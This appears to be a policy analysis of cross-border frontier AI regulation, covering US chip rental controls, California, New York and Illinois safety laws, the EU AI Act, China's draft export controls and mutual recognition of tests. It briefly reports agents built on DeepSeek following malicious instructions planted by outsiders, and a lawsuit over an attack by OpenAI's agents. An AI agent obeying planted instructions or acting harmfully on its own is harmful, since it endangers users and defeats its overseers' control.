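Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre with 5,000 H100s and rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. The Malaysian company has until 17 February 2027 to get an American licence or stop serving the customer. If it does neither, it faces "future export restrictions", so it may be unable to buy more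 chips. American law applies because of the technology in the chips, even though both companies are Asian and the service takes place in Malaysia.

The threshold is low enough to matter for frontier training. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s need about 38 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a year for one of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres count as a single site if they work together as one.

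Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Chips for American-owned companies there are exempt, subject to monthly reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States. This gives the five governments a reason to help enforce rules they never agreed to.

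Cloud providers reacted within days, and by 26 November they were refusing all rentals to Chinese companies, according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026). This went further than the law required, because the rule exempts smaller users and the recommendation systems of online shops. Nvidia had reportedly acted even earlier, instructing foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, 2026).

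*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, relays reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks have suspended loans for data centres there. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises the firm's estimate that $12.58 billion of cloud business had been delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business may return once customers have licences.

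SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 GW have ended up in China. If they were all H100s, there would be about 1.1 million of them, which is above Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 but within its range. As evidence, Nanos and colleagues point out that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. The gap shows that many servers take an indirect route, but it is a poor measure of smuggling because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers that anyone may export.

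These controls affect who can train a frontier model, but the published conditions do not require anyone to train it safely. A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips will do less training, or will train on chips in China and use foreign data centres only to run its models, as SemiAnalysis expects. The controls give it no new reason to test for dangerous abilities. The November rule also removed a control with some value for safety, a Biden-era regulation that would have required licences to export the parameters of certain advanced models but was never enforced.

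### Tests, contracts and tariffs

Washington has also used voluntary tests, its own purchases and trade threats to influence developers and foreign regulators. It did not need a new AI law for any of them:

| Measure | Legal basis | Date | Target | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Since October 2022; rented chips since November 2026 | Chinese companies and their suppliers anywhere | Cloud providers refuse Chinese customers |
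| Federal testing | Voluntary agreements | Since August 2024 | American developers, and foreign models that anyone can download | Some tests before release, but no power to delay one |
| Purchasing terms | Executive Order 14319 | July 2025 | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | No clear change in models sold abroad |
| Trade threats | Mainly Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 | Since February 2025 | EU digital rules and fines | Difficult to separate from European companies' own lobbying |

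The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American safety institute, runs the federal tests. Its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 may have influenced buyers in other countries. The centre found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by outsiders. The centre may have a conflict of interest because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, but buyers can download DeepSeek's model and repeat the test.

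Under the purchasing order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", which have little to do with catastrophic risk. The government's purchasing power can even weaken a developer's safety rules. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Other developers now know that they may be treated the same way if they insist on such limits.

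The trade threats are aimed mostly at EU rules for online platforms. In February 2025 Donald Trump told his trade officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital rules and fines. That December his trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral AI, France's leading developer, as a possible target. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI, but dozens of European companies, including Mistral, had also asked for a delay. The duties for frontier models, which affect American developers most, barely changed, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule.

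American support may have made companies more willing to resist. The Brussels Times reports that some American firms challenged EU digital rules in court, while others redesigned only their European services. Limiting changes to Europe directly weakens the Brussels Effect.

### What the states require

Binding American safety rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The table compares them with the EU's AI Act and the Code of Practice that most leading American developers have signed.

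| | European Union | US states |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models sold in the EU and presumed to pose systemic risk, generally above 10²⁵ FLOP | California and New York: developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue over $500 million. Illinois: large frontier developers |
| Safety framework | Signatories of the Code send it to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary | Developers must publish it |
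| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours |
| Outside checks | The Code calls for outside evaluators in many cases | Illinois: an independent audit every year from 2028. California and New York: none |
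| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state laws require more openness than the EU does, but carry much smaller fines. For a developer with $10 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine is $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a company that wanted to break its own framework, though the company might fear the publicity.

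California and the EU also define incidents differently. In California, the theft of a model's parameters counts only if it causes death or injury. The EU's Code covers a serious breach even if nobody is hurt, so a developer might have to report a theft to the EU within five days but not to California at all.

### Why the developers' home state matters

Bradford's theory starts from the size of a market and does not capture the power a state has when many developers are based there. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, can protect employees who report dangers, question executives under oath and sue a company where its staff and records are. In November it sued OpenAI over the summer's attack by the company's agents. The European AI Office had to send written questions about the same kind of incident, and it cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco.

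California's rule also applies before a model leaves the country. A safety framework describes how a company tests and guards its models during development, so a Brazilian customer benefits if the company follows it. The company would gain little by writing a weaker framework for Brazil. The audits that Illinois requires also benefit customers abroad, and could become the first regular outside check on whether developers do what they promise. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement the first of its kind in a state law.

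States copy each other too. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she described it as building on California's framework, and New York's legislators then amended it to match California's law more closely. This is better evidence of influence than most examples from the AI Act, because the later lawmakers said which law they were building on. Because the two laws are similar, a developer can use much the same framework in each state, with the shortest deadline and the strictest audit as its national standard.

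The laws still set a low minimum standard. Many of their requirements resemble what leading companies had already promised at the Seoul summit, and each company chooses the risks it will accept. The laws also have little force against a Chinese developer with no staff or assets in the United States.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override state law with federal law, a power called preemption. Supporters of preempting state AI laws argue that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents fear that Congress would remove the states' safeguards without replacing them.

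In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again that November but failed (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law breaches the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal one.

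More recent proposals offer federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would also put existing federal AI programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

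A Senate draft reported in September would go further by requiring AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, letting the government block unsafe models, and overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law.

The choice between these drafts matters outside the United States. If the US government could block a dangerous model before release, people in every country would be safer from it, and the EU would have less need to act. If Congress replaced state laws with only voluntary tests, EU law would contain the only binding duties written for the leading American developers.

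### What China exports

China's domestic rules are stricter than American ones in some respects. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that can influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. Its models must not produce content that undermines state power or national unity. But the rules do not apply to services that people in mainland China cannot use, so a Chinese chatbot built only for Brazil does not need to be assessed or registered.

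Some of those rules can still affect users in Brazil through the way the model was trained. A developer that trains a model to avoid forbidden subjects at home will often release the same model abroad, because training a second one costs more. The American centre that tested DeepSeek found that its models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. This influence on what foreign users read is documented, but users can remove it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 that would answer questions Chinese censors forbid. There is much less evidence that Chinese models have spread a safety practice, such as testing whether a model would help someone make biological weapons.

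Supplying infrastructure has so far given China less influence over AI than over telephone networks. Huawei has few AI chips to spare, and American pressure discourages buyers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use Huawei's AI chips in a national project, just after the US government had warned companies about the risks of using them. Her office withdrew the statement a day later.

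The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Chinese companies such as ZTE and Dahua were also drafting standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards poorer countries often adopt. That work concerned surveillance and is not evidence that Chinese companies have set standards for frontier safety. The World AI Cooperation Organization could give China another way to promote standards, but its founding treaty is not yet known to be in force.

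### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be banned and 26 restricted, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The proposed bans cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve national defence or core government work.

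The draft distinguishes between handing over a model and letting foreigners use it. Alibaba would need permission to install a model containing restricted technology on a Brazilian bank's own servers, but not to let the bank's staff use the same model through a website or an app. Technology that a company has already released openly is exempt too, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

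The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now restricts foreigners' remote use of chips and has dropped its planned control on model parameters. China would do nearly the reverse, restricting the transfer of models but not remote use. Each government is guarding what it thinks its rival could exploit, but China also wants its companies to keep selling abroad.

China's commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. It also called the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). If officials refused to license a model because it could attack power grids, the controls would make other countries safer. Officials could equally use the controls to deny rivals a commercial advantage. The consultation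 ended on 15 November, and until final rules appear, exporters must register certain transfers.

China may adopt an even stricter policy. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If future Chinese models stayed closed, foreign governments would have fewer uncontrolled copies to worry about, but they would lose their main alternative to American suppliers.

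### Who regulates each stage

No jurisdiction regulates frontier AI from the chip to the user:

| Stage | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No common AI rule; the Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's machines | Licences for advanced chips, including many that foreigners own | Controls on rare earths; draft controls on some chip design technology |
| Training | Risk and security duties for developers that sell in the EU, with no cap | State laws on published frameworks, with no cap | Rules on training data for public services |
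| Release | No licence, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Voluntary federal tests; California requires a public report on each new frontier model | Assessment and registration for many public services at home; draft limits on transfers abroad |
| Use | Bans on some uses; most high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Mainly state laws, laws for particular industries and lawsuits | Content and labelling rules at home |

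On this evidence, the United States is the only one of the three that already controls a stage well beyond its borders, because its chip rules determine how much frontier training most other countries can do. The EU has the broadest legal power over the release of foreign models but has barely used it. Training is the least regulated stage, since developers in all three may train models as large as they can afford. Each country still largely sets its own rules on use.

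The EU and the American states are converging on written safety frameworks and incident reports. They regulate many of the same companies, whose earlier promises helped shape these practices. A developer can write one framework that satisfies both the EU and California, and prepare a first incident report to meet the shortest deadline. But EU and state rules still differ widely in their penalties and definitions, and Congress could override the state laws.

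China has adopted comparable rules only in part. Since November 2025 it has required ordinary network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, a much shorter deadline than the EU's Code or the American state laws set for AI incidents. The rule covers many kinds of attacks and failures but was not written for AI systems that escape their developers' control. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for frontier risks in July 2025, but Chinese law does not require companies to publish one.

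The American and Chinese systems are separating in trade, as both countries require more licences and share less technology. That makes public documents more useful to everyone else. A regulator in Nairobi can read the framework that California requires OpenAI to publish, but not the file a Chinese developer submits to register a chatbot or the full report OpenAI sends to the AI Office.

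## Whether a single de facto regulator is a danger or a useful substitute

A de facto regulator is a jurisdiction whose rules govern conduct well beyond its borders without other states' agreement. The United States already comes close to this for AI chips, and the EU could become one for the release of frontier models. Critics would prefer rules that every affected country had negotiated. But a treaty limiting frontier AI is unlikely soon, so many governments must choose between relying on another country's rules and having none that would influence frontier developers.

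### Rules without a vote

People in Kenya use American models but can't vote for the US Congress or the European Parliament. Their government can complain, but complaints work best when they come from countries that can retaliate. In April 2013, for example, the EU suspended its emissions charge on intercontinental flights after protests, particularly from China, India and the United States (Carbon Market Watch, 2014).

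In July 2026 the European Commission proposed charging some of those flights from 2029. According to Euronews' *International flights set to pay carbon costs under EU ETS review* (2026), the charge would apply to arrivals from within 5,000 kilometres, including flights from the Middle East, but would exempt flights from the United States and China. Whatever the Commission's reasons for choosing that distance, it would give the two governments best able to retaliate little reason to object.

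Privacy law shows a similar imbalance. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, counted 16 EU adequacy decisions, which approve free data transfers. Only two were for countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay. The EU had supported Kenya's privacy bill and later presented it as a model, but Kenya still had no adequacy decision.

Outsiders' lack of a vote on a foreign rule matters less when companies spread the rule voluntarily. If a developer makes a model safer for Europeans and sells the same model in Kenya, Kenya's parliament can still require stricter safeguards, though it may not be able to get a less restricted version. Treaties don't guarantee an equal say either, since MIRI's draft treaty would initially give votes only to the United States and China. The objection is strongest when a foreign rule deprives outsiders of something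 they cannot easily replace, as when American chip controls apply to a data centre in Malaysia.

### What copied rules cost poorer countries

Bhatti wrote her report for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF. She calls the Brussels Effect "regulatory imperialism" and urges poorer countries not to adopt EU-style rules for AI and data wholesale. She writes much more about the costs of regulation than about what people gain from privacy.

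Her best evidence concerns governments that copied the GDPR without the means to enforce it. Kenya's data protection authority reported that it lacked 76% of the resources its plan required. Egypt passed a law in 2020 but had not set up an authority by 2022. That year, Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 transfers of data abroad and fined nobody. If officials approve nearly every transfer, requiring approval takes up companies' time and protects few people.

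Bhatti also argues that copied rules favour foreign firms. In 2021 the number of Western companies selling privacy technology in Brazil rose from none to 17, compared with four Brazilian ones. That is a loss for Brazilian suppliers, but it may have given Brazilian customers the tools sooner.

Her figures for the wider economy are weaker. One study she cites found that restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR took effect only in May 2018. Another study's estimate that the GDPR reduced profits by 8.1% is for European companies. Bhatti also reports that Kenya's technology start-ups attracted over $1 billion between 2012 and 2018, but she gives no comparable figure for the years after Kenya passed its privacy law.

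On AI itself, Bhatti names only Brazil, Peru and Turkey as countries that have adopted or proposed laws like the AI Act. India and South Africa chose to rely on existing laws and rules for particular industries. Their choice suggests the EU has much less power to compel other countries than the phrase "regulatory imperialism" implies.

The opposite argument is that poorer countries would otherwise have little protection. Existing laws against fraud or discrimination also apply to people who use AI, but they seldom let a government examine how a foreign developer tests its models. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, point out that most proposed AI rules need technical expertise that many governments lack, so some may in effect outsource the work to the EU. A regulator that lacks the resources to test a frontier model would benefit if somebody else did.

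Who pays also depends on how the rules reach a country. If Kenya copied the AI Act's rules for hiring systems, its government would have to pay for enforcement and its companies for compliance. If Kenyans use a model that an American company has tested for the European market, that company bears most of the cost, though it may raise its prices.

But the protection might suit Kenya poorly. The Act requires frontier developers to assess systemic risks in the EU, not in Africa. Swahili is not an official EU language, and the safety institutes found that models' safeguards work better in some languages than in others. A developer could comply with the Act and still sell Kenyans a model whose safeguards often fail in Swahili.

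### When everyone copies a mistake

In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the United States began to require oil tankers to have double hulls, and international rules soon followed. But designers were still using guidelines written for single hulls. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that some approved ships had cargo tanks running the full width of the hull with no dividing wall. In an accident, these ships would on average spill about twice as much oil as double-hulled tankers with a wall. Four of the 19 designs the report analysed could become unstable during loading or unloading. More than half of the double-hulled tankers below 160,000 tonnes had full-width tanks.

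The flawed ships complied with the international design rules, so a treaty can spread a mistake as widely as one country's law can. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, was also the first to draft a rule against the instability. The Council complained that the United States had not led the work on design guidelines. It was useful to have a second body that could correct the first. The Council still concluded that properly designed double hulls would greatly reduce spills.

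Almada and Radu think the AI Act contains a flaw that could spread in this way. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power over the single market and borrowed the methods of product safety law. Under that law, risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a lift that might fall, but less well for software that puts the same group of people at a slight disadvantage in thousands of job applications, because each harm is small.

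The flaw could then narrow the reach of EU policy. The EU wants to export its values, but companies and foreign legislatures would adopt an Act that only partly protects those values. Many people would assume that a system that meets the Act's standards also respects their rights. Once the Act had spread, the EU would also find it harder to fill the gaps through a treaty.

So far this side effect is probably small, because few legislatures have copied the Act closely. The criticism also applies more to hiring and policing than to frontier safety, since cyberattacks and pathogens cause the kinds of physical and financial harm that safety regulators are used to. But nobody can yet measure the probability that a developer will lose control of a model, so multiplying it by severity gives a result that looks more precise than it is.

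### Pressure on a single rule-maker

Lobbying pays better when one government's rules apply in many countries. Suppose weaker rules would save a company $2 million in each of ten countries, and a lobbying campaign costs $5 million. Ten separate campaigns would lose money. If all ten countries follow one regulator, a single campaign saves $20 million.

Crum reports that pressure from the American government, European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act in 2025. That pressure may have contributed to the later delay of the high-risk rules, though the technical standards also weren't ready. After the EU retreated over aviation, *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions*, from the Finnish research institute FIIA, warned that the EU might become vulnerable to pressure on other rules that affect foreigners.

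Opponents can weaken treaties too. In 2025 a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked a global carbon price for shipping that members of the International Maritime Organization had agreed earlier that year. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the compromise from December 2026 would let shipowners who miss their targets invest in green projects, and they could earn a return on that investment, instead of paying into a fund. A single regulator is therefore not always easier to pressure than a large negotiation, in which a determined minority can block a decision.

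A rule that depends on one government can also lapse when that government changes course. The EU's aviation charge was supposed to stop for one year, but the EU extended the pause until the end of 2016, and in 2017 negotiators agreed to extend it to the end of 2023, according to Carbon Market Watch (2017). If the Commission's new proposal succeeds, the first of the exempted flights will start paying almost 16 years after the pause began.

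How long a rule's effects last depends partly on the product. A tanker built with two hulls keeps both if the law changes, but an AI developer could drop a safety test before its next release. AI rules therefore need continuing enforcement more than shipbuilding rules do.

### Speed and a floor when talks fail

The AI Act entered into force a little over three years after the Commission proposed it. The Council of Europe set up its first committee on AI in 2019, and seven years later its convention still lacked most of the ratifications it needed. Neither process kept pace with the technology, but the AI Act already lets European regulators question frontier developers, whereas the convention does not yet bind anyone.

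The IMO agreed in 2023 to aim for net-zero emissions from shipping by around 2050. Gao (2026) reported in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that its latest session ended on 4 December 2026 without adopting the measures. Most members, including China and the EU, supported them, but the IMO's secretary-general argued that forcing a vote could make it harder to agree afterwards on guidelines, verification and certification. With this delay, ships will have to comply from 2030 at the earliest. Voyages to and from EU ports remain covered because the EU has charged shipowners for part of the emissions on them since 2024.

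EU law could provide the same kind of floor for frontier AI if treaty talks failed or Congress overrode the American state laws. That floor would be low, because the Act lets developers judge for themselves whether a model is safe enough. Treaty negotiators could also learn from European experience, such as whether the two-day and five-day deadlines for reporting serious incidents under the EU's Code of Practice had worked.

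### Whether unilateral rules lead to treaties

The American tanker law led to a treaty rule within a few years. According to National Academies Press, the United States asked the IMO in November 1990 to require double hulls worldwide, and this request eventually led to Regulation 13F of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. The regulation covered tankers ordered from July 1993, three years after the American cut-off date.

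This was easier because the United States accounted for about 30% of the world's seaborne oil movements, so few large shipowners could ignore its law. A tanker built for American ports could also sail to any other port. The National Research Council put the extra cost at about ten cents a barrel, or at most 1% of the oil's delivered cost.

The United States got the treaty rule it sought but did not fully accept it. MarineLink's *Double Hull Update* notes that MARPOL allowed an alternative design with an extra deck in the cargo tanks, which American law did not. In 2002 the United States declared that later amendments would not bind it without its specific approval, and it kept its own law as the standard for ships entering its waters.

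In data protection, the EU's rules may have displaced an African alternative. The African Union adopted a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention, in 2014. When Kenya wrote its privacy law in 2019, it borrowed heavily from the GDPR instead. Bhatti sees this as European influence displacing the African treaty. That may be partly right, since only the EU could offer free flows of European data. But the treaty had not yet entered into force, which gave Kenya another reason to use a different model. Kenya later considered joining the treaty as well.

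A unilateral rule can also limit what goes into a treaty. Almada and Radu describe how EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention in November 2022. Under the draft instructions, the Commission was to seek a text fully compatible with the AI Act. The convention still went ahead, but the EU's own legislation restricted what its negotiators could accept.

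In aviation, one European rule has both encouraged an international scheme and threatened it. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the EU paused its carbon charge to give ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, time to act, and ICAO's members agreed on a global carbon-offsetting scheme in October 2016. The EU probably hastened that agreement but did not start the process. Uniting Aviation's *The evolution of market-based measures* shows that ICAO had been studying such schemes since about 1998 and in 2001 had urged states not to impose emission levies on their own. *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East* (Lecca, 2026) reports that ICAO now thinks the European Commission's new plan would undermine the global scheme.

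Like the tanker rule, the EU's duties for frontier developers cost little compared with the product's value and apply to something that companies sell worldwide. But the country with the most market power also asked for the tanker treaty. The US government opposes global governance of AI, so the EU's rules are unlikely to become a treaty unless it first adopts something similar.

### Learning from one another

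Crum's alternative to a single rule-setter is mutual learning, which political scientists call experimentalist governance. Governments share broad aims, such as safety and innovation, but each chooses its own methods. They compare results and copy what seems to work in conditions like their own. Their rules may converge, or stay different where conditions differ.

The AI Act itself tries two approaches to enforcement. National authorities will enforce many of the rules for high-risk systems, while the EU's AI Office supervises frontier developers centrally. Crum thinks one approach may eventually dominate. Legislators elsewhere could wait to see under which approach regulators catch more problems before choosing one.

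Regulatory experiments with frontier AI are harder to learn from, because the same few companies operate almost everywhere. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028 and California will not, but a large developer will probably follow one safety policy in both states. Legislators in another country, such as Brazil, would learn more by comparing the developer's record before and after 2028 than by comparing the two states.

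Mutual learning also depends on governments being able to survive their mistakes. A country that tries weak rules for hiring software mainly harms its own job applicants and can change the rules later, but one that tries weak rules against loss of control endangers everybody, perhaps irreversibly. Crum's approach therefore suits everyday harms better than catastrophic ones, although governments could still learn from near misses such as last summer's break-ins if they shared the details.

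### One test for three countries

Governments can reduce their dependence on a single regulator without a new treaty by accepting each other's tests, as many already do for chemicals. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* describes a binding decision that has required members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, since 1981 to accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and quality standards. Inspectors from other countries evaluate each national monitoring programme every ten years. Companies can report a government that rejects a valid study.

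Seven countries outside the OECD also take part, including Brazil, India and South Africa. The system saves around €309 million a year, according to the OECD. Governments accept the data but still decide for themselves whether a chemical is safe enough. They give up much less control than they would under Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify whole countries.

Suppose a developer in Seoul wants to sell a model in Britain, Japan and Brazil, which each require a test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Three separate tests would cost $2 million each, or $6 million in total. If the regulators instead agree on a method, let a British laboratory run the test once, and each spend $200,000 reviewing the results, the total falls to $2.6 million.

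The laboratory records which version of the model it tested and finds that the model completes 12 of 100 simulated attacks. Britain's limit is 20 and Japan's is 15, so both allow the model. Brazil's limit is 10, so the developer must add safeguards before selling the model there. All three countries accept the same test but apply their own standards.

Their trust could be misplaced for several reasons. A chemical stays the same after a test, but the developer may update the model a month later, or a Brazilian company may connect it to tools that make it more capable. Safeguards that worked in English may fail in Portuguese. If the developer chooses and pays the laboratory, laboratories may compete by being lenient, and an inspection every ten years would come too late to stop them. The British government might also classify the most worrying results and share only a summary with Brazil.

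A single test can also make everyone miss the same danger. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 10% of the time. If three countries tested independently and shared any warning, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time. Relying on one test would save them $3.4 million but make a miss a hundred times as likely.

In practice the tests would not be fully independent. If half of the misses came from a weakness shared by all three tests, using all three would still miss the danger about 5% of the time, and using two would do nearly as well. Some of the savings would therefore be best spent on a second test that uses a different method from the first.

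### Standards, consultation and expiry dates

Countries need shared technical standards before they accept each other's tests. Almada and Radu object that the bodies that write such standards are private, hold their discussions in technical language and rarely admit the public. Members of these bodies can reasonably decide how many attempts a model gets at each task, but Brazil's government should decide how much risk of a cyberattack Brazil tolerates, because that is a political question.

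Affected states could also have a right to be consulted. Members of the World Trade Organization can already challenge each other's product rules in its committee on technical barriers to trade. The OECD reports that 26% of the concerns they raised there between 2015 and 2017 were about measures that cited environmental protection. But the committee covers trade in goods, so it may not cover rules for models used online. The EU could instead invite foreign governments to comment on changes to its Code of Practice and promise them written answers. Kenya, for example, could then ask for models to be tested in Swahili. Countries like Kenya would need money and experts to take part, or the comments would come mostly from the US government and large companies.

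An expiry clause would force the rule's author to reconsider the rule, but the clause's effect depends on what happens if nobody acts. The EU's aviation charge would have returned when the exemption expired, but the EU kept extending the exemption. An expiry clause can also put pressure on the people a rule affects. Bhatti notes that Britain's data adequacy decision is the only one with such a clause, which gives the Commission extra leverage over British privacy law.

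For frontier AI, different parts of a rule should expire at different times. A compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so it should lapse within a year or two unless regulators renew or replace it. The duty to test and protect models should last until a treaty at least as strict takes effect. If that duty had a fixed end date, companies could wait for that date instead of complying.
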